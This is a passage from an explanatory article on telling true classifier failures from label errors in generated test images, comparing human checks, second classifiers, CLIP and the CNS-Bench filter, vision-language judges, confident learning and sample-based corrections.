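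The check works less well when the classes are closer together. With centres at −1 and +1, the check for A accepts values up to 0.96 and the check for B accepts values down to −0.96, so any value between −0.96 and 0.96 passes with either label. At x = 0.9, B is six times as likely as A, but the point still passes as an A, as would 48% of real Bs. Similarly, a digit that could be a 4 but looks much more like a 9 can pass as a 4, because the check measures only how well it fits the fours.

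The check would also reject many fives with grey noise. Comparing the density for "5" with the densities for the other nine digits would help with both problems, but a program that does this is a classifier.

### Asking people to name the class

The most direct check is to show people the image without its assumed label and ask them to pick a class from a list or say that none fits. If they agree on a different class, the label is wrong. Maryam and colleagues did this for their 2024 benchmark, using only workers with an approval rate above 95%. Their ImageNet list mixed the expected class with the eight classes the classifier predicted most often, so nothing marked the expected one.

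Hiding the label matters because a suggestion may influence the answer. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), trained annotators relabelled two groups of hard ImageNet photographs (1,894 and 1,078). For each photograph, they saw four anonymous suggestions from GPT-4o, another model, the original ImageNet label and an earlier round of human corrections. GPT-4o had matched about 34% of the earlier corrections but matched 55% of the new labels. For about half of the photographs, the annotators replaced the earlier label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it.

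The paper attributes this to mistakes in the earlier round, whose labels were completely wrong for 50.6% of one group and 8.7% of the other. Some annotators may also have accepted a plausible suggestion. Either way, one person's answer isn't a safe standard for hard images, although most people can tell a 5 from a 6 more easily than they can tell similar ImageNet classes apart.

People also differ in how strict they are. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, two labellers disagreed on 46 images in one comparison, and the same labeller failed the image in 44 of those cases. If a tester drops the disputed images, the remaining passes are essentially the ones the stricter labeller accepted. Adding a third judge and taking a majority vote would make the result depend less on one person.

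The time needed for human checks grows with the number of images. Two answers for each of the 1,819 misclassified images in the 2024 benchmark make 3,638 answers, or about five hours of work at five seconds each. At the same speed, two answers for each of 420,000 images would take nearly 1,200 hours.

### Using a second classifier

Checking labels with a second classifier is much faster. The tester keeps a reported failure if the second classifier agrees with the assumed label and discards it otherwise.

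Checking labels with a classifier can work well in a simple setting. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses images of one coloured shape in front of another, and three small networks identify the front shape, the back shape and the two colours. The researchers trained these networks on 54,000 original images and 54,000 generated ones, to adapt them to the generator's style. On another 5,400 generated images that people had labelled, the accuracy was 96.63%, or about 180 mistakes. But there were only three shapes and six colour pairs, and nobody had searched for images that would confuse a classifier.

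Checking labels with a second classifier is harder when the images come from a search for misclassifications. Suppose the search reports 100 failures, of which 60 are label errors and 40 are true failures, and the tester keeps only the images where the second classifier agrees with the assumed label. It agrees on 5% of the label errors, so 3 of them stay. But it was trained on the same images as the classifier under test and makes the same mistake on half of the true failures, so the tester discards 20 of those. Of the 23 images kept, 20 (87%) are true failures.

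The lost half of the failures are the ones that both classifiers share, so they aren't a random sample. For example, both might classify a 5 with an odd hook as a 6. An engineer would particularly want to know about such a fault, since replacing one classifier with the other wouldn't fix it. If the second classifier shared only a tenth of the failures, 36 true failures would remain along with the 3 label errors.

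A tester could use three extra classifiers instead of one. The table shows the results if each has the same error rates as the classifier in the example and they make their mistakes independently.

| The tester keeps an image if | Label errors kept, out of 60 | True failures kept, out of 40 | True failures among the images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra classifier agrees with the label | 3 | 20 | 87% |
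| At least one of three agrees | 9 | 35 | 80% |
| At least two of three agree | Under 1 | 20 | 98% |
| All three agree | 0 | 5 | Nearly 100% |

A majority vote removes almost all the label errors but doesn't recover any of the lost failures. Keeping every image that at least one classifier supports recovers most of those failures but lets through a few more label errors. But classifiers trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so in practice all the results would be closer to the top row. A classifier trained on different data is therefore more useful than several similar ones.

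### Comparing the image with class names

CLIP is a natural candidate because it learned from captioned pictures rather than ImageNet labels. It turns an image and a text into lists of numbers, a and b, and training makes the lists similar for pictures and captions that belong together. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine

a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. To check an image filed as "pizza", the tester compares it with the text "A picture of a pizza" and rejects it if the similarity is too low.

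A threshold on this one similarity has the same weakness as a class-by-class density. A picture of a husky may be similar enough to the text "malamute" to pass, even if it is more similar to "husky". The tester can avoid this by comparing the picture with every class name and checking which fits best.

CLIP isn't especially accurate at this, though. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) lists ImageNet accuracies of 55.0% to 76.3% for six versions of CLIP, while most of the networks trained on ImageNet labels reached about 80% or more. A tester who kept only images where CLIP's best-fitting name matched the label would discard at least about a quarter of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, and probably a larger share of unusual ones.

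### How CNS-Bench filtered its images

CNS-Bench tests how well classifiers cope with changes such as snow, fog or a cartoon style as they become stronger. Dünkel and colleagues generated the images with Stable Diffusion 2.0. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 kinds of change, they trained an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights, and used

θ* = θ + s·θₐ

where θ stands for the original weights, θₐ for the adapter and s for the strength of the change. At high values of s, a saxophone can become a drawing that nobody would recognise as one. They call such images out-of-class, a term that covers both label errors and invalid images.

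To develop a filter, they generated 24,000 images with snow or a cartoon style. They removed series that looked wrong before the change, which left about 18,000 images. They accepted about 15,000 of these as correct without human review, because several classifiers and CLIP supported the label. Fourteen graduate students labelled the remaining 2,700, with two students per image.

The students chose between "class", "partly class" and "not class". An image was out-of-class if either person chose "not class". Otherwise, it was clearly in class if at least one person chose "class". The students could see the class name, and the instructions for "partly class" included images that seem to fit once the name is known. They might have accepted some images they would have named differently without the label.

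The counts show how quickly the labels become unreliable as the change gets stronger.

| Strength of the change | Images | Clearly in class | Not clearly in class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,966 | 2,955 | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 2,966 | 2,906 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 2,966 | 2,740 | 7.6% |
| 2.0 | 2,966 | 2,498 | 15.8% |
| 2.5 | 2,966 | 2,110 | 28.9% |

The filter combines four similarity scores. Two use CLIP to compare the changed image with the class name alone and with a text that names both the class and the change, such as "A picture of a fox in heavy snow". The other two compare the changed image with the original, using features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. Dünkel and colleagues set each threshold to catch more than 90% of the out-of-class images, and removed an image if at least two of the four scores fell below their thresholds.

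| Filter | Out-of-class images removed | In-class images removed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text similarity alone | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| All four similarities | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The share of correct decisions implies that roughly 4% of the images were out-of-class, though rounding makes this a loose estimate. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 images would contain 40 out-of-class images. The combined filter would remove 35 of them, along with 115 good images. CLIP's text similarity alone would remove 36, along with 346 good images.

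On the unfiltered benchmark, a ResNet-50 classifier looked less robust than it did on the images that people had approved. With the CLIP filter, it looked more robust, because the filter had removed many difficult images with correct labels. The combined filter gave results close to those from the human labels. Dünkel and colleagues seem to have measured this filter's errors on the same images they used to choose its thresholds, so it may do somewhat worse on new images.

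Dünkel and colleagues then had two people check each of 300 random images from the finished benchmark, and 3 were out-of-class. That is a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.9%, or roughly 650 to 5,600 of the benchmark's 192,168 images. They had started with 420,000 images and discarded more than half. Many of the discarded images were probably valid, because they used a starting image only if its versions at all six strengths, including the unchanged one, were valid.

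They left networks trained on ImageNet out of the filter because they mainly wanted to test those. But the benchmark also tests versions of CLIP and DINOv2, and the filter isn't independent of these versions. Their accuracy drops by an average of 1 to 4 percentage points, compared with 5 to 6 for the ResNet family. These models may be more robust, or the filter may have removed some of the images they would have got wrong.

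Unlike CNS-Bench, a test input generator searches for images that a particular classifier gets wrong. Its failure log probably has a much higher share of label errors than CNS-Bench does, so even a filter that removed 88% of those errors would leave more behind.

### Vision-language models as judges

A newer option is a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. Unlike the validity judges in the previous section, it would have to name the class. Recent studies have tested such models on the related task of judging whether a generated image matches its prompt.

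Automatic evaluation can agree closely with people. For *GenOlympiad* (2026), 41 people answered 365 questions about images from five generators, with three people per question. The automatic evaluation matched the majority's pass-or-fail verdict on 348 questions (95.3%). But 117 of the questions required finding evidence in the picture first, and when the researchers asked a model these directly, it gave the same answer as people on only 80 (68.4%). The two rates measure slightly different things, but they suggest that a tester should test the exact wording and procedure before trusting a model's verdicts.

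Good average agreement can also hide errors that matter. *DifFRACT* (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, to label images from experiments on a diffusion model. In four of five experiments, Qwen agreed with a human annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. But in one comparison, a difference of 7.9 percentage points with human labels fell to 2.5 with Qwen's and was no longer statistically significant.

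Several models voting together may be less independent than they appear. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), two vision-language models scored how well images matched their descriptions. People disagreed with the resulting decisions on 14.11% of 900 examples. The two models' scores correlated at 0.881 with each other, but their average correlated at only 0.718 with the human scores. Noise in the human ratings may account for part of the gap. But if the models also share mistakes, adding a second model would save few of the true failures in the example above.

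Old checkers can also misjudge images from new generators. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GenEval, an automatic benchmark that combines an object detector with CLIP, rejected 227 images from the paper's system. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of those images (84%). No people checked them, so GPT-5.5 could be wrong about some, but a tester who switches to a newer generator should probably test the checker again.

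Checks that can catch a wrong label take fairly little computation. The detector-based judge in *NegT2IBench* (2026) has 1.24 billion parameters and takes 0.78 seconds per image on one graphics processor. At that speed, it could process the 1,819 failures from the 2024 benchmark in about 24 minutes and 420,000 images in just under four days. Vision-language models that answer a separate question for each part of an image need more computation with each question, but checking a class takes only one.

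None of these studies used images from a search for misclassifications, and such images may show a shape halfway between two digits. Agreement rates may therefore be lower for the images in a tester's failure log than in these studies.

### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for wrong labels in a whole collection at once. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start with a classifier's probabilities for images it hasn't trained on. They divide the collection into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every image has a prediction. Each class j then gets its own threshold:

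tⱼ = the average of p(j|x) over all images labelled j

The method counts an image as probably belonging to class j if the classifier's probability for j is at least the threshold tⱼ. If several classes qualify, it picks the one with the highest probability, and if none do, it leaves the image out. Separate thresholds help because a classifier may be more confident about some classes than others.

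In an example with eight images and two classes, the four images labelled "5" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 for being a 5, so the threshold for "5" is their average, 0.625. The four labelled "6" have probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.6 for being a 6, so the threshold for "6" is 0.8. The last image labelled "5" has a probability of 0.9 for "6", which is above 0.8, so it counts as a probable 6. The last image labelled "6" doesn't reach either threshold, so it isn't counted.

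| | Probably a 5 | Probably a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "5" | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled "6" | 0 | 3 |

The 1 in the top right corner is the suspected label error. To estimate the error rate, the method scales each row back up to the number of images with that label. The bottom row becomes 0 and 4, so the estimate is one wrong label in eight, or 12.5%.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied this method to ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound, and had people check the examples it flagged. Five workers reviewed each example, and each worker chose the given class, the class the method suggested, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose only the given class.

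| Collection | Suspects checked | Confirmed as wrong | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| QuickDraw (quick sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |

On average across the ten collections, people confirmed that 51% of the labels the method flagged were wrong. For ImageNet, they had to check only 5,440 of 50,000 photographs. Nobody checked the rest, so it isn't known how many wrong labels the method missed.

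A wrong label doesn't always have an obvious replacement. For 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed ImageNet errors, most workers agreed on the suggested class. For the rest, they saw both classes or neither, or couldn't agree.

For a tester, the false suspects are the main problem. On MNIST, 85 of the 100 suspects had the right label, and one false suspect shown in the paper is probably just a badly drawn 5. A test generator is supposed to find digits like this, so a tester who deleted every suspect would delete true failures. Confident learning is more useful for choosing which images people should check first.

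Northcutt and colleagues' method doesn't transfer directly to generated images. It assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, whereas a search produces label errors mainly among images that have moved away from their seed. The proof that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones also requires a true 5 to be more likely to carry the label "5" than a true 6 is. In Riccio and Tonella's digit batches, every image had the label "5" whatever it showed, so this condition fails, and a classifier trained on such a batch would have only one label to learn.

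A tester could instead train the classifier on real digits, calculate the thresholds from those, and apply them to the generated images. This is a second classifier with a separate threshold for each class, and it can lose true failures in the same way.

### Correcting the count with a sample

If the tester mainly needs to know how many true failures the log contains, people don't have to check every image. Suppose a log lists 1,000 failures, and people look at 100 of them, chosen at random, and find that 40 kept their label. The best estimate is 400 true failures. The Wilson interval gives a range that allows for chance:

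(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of images checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.4 and n = 100, the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.50, so the log contains roughly 310 to 500 true failures. If people checked 400 images and found the same share, the range would narrow to about 350 to 450. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for mistakes by the judges.

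A sample of the images a filter discards can also show how many true failures it loses, which a sample of the kept images can't. If the second classifier from the earlier example screened these 1,000 failures, it would keep 230 and discard 770, including 200 true failures. People who checked 100 of the discarded images at random would find about 26 true failures, and the tester would know that the filter was losing roughly as many true failures as it kept.

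The correction also matters when choosing between classifiers. In Northcutt and colleagues' 2021 experiments, larger networks were more likely to reproduce the systematic errors in the original labels, which raised their measured accuracy. Correcting the existing errors didn't change the ranking of the ImageNet classifiers. But if the share of originally mislabelled photographs had been 6 percentage points higher, the small ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Logs of generated failures can easily contain a far larger share of wrong labels than that.

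### Retraining on the images

If a developer retrained the classifier on the 100 reported failures from the earlier example, it would learn a wrong answer from 60 of them. If the developer used only the 23 left after the second classifier's check, it would learn a wrong answer from 3.

Retraining on filtered images can make a model more robust. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts of their generated images and ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, rose from 27.34% to 37.57%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.15% to 78.11%. They didn't repeat the training with unfiltered images, so the result doesn't show how much the filter contributed. *DILLEMA* (2025) also reports greater robustness after retraining on generated test images.

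Some direct evidence supports removing wrong labels before training. In 2019, Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to find ImageNet images with suspect labels, deleted them, and trained new classifiers on the rest. This improved accuracy moderately, although random label errors did little harm in Peng and Jin's experiments. *VisionFoundry* describes a pipeline in which Gemini-3-Pro makes the decision about each training image, without any human correction. When a retraining set is as small as the 114 digits that Guo and colleagues added, people can check every label in a few minutes.
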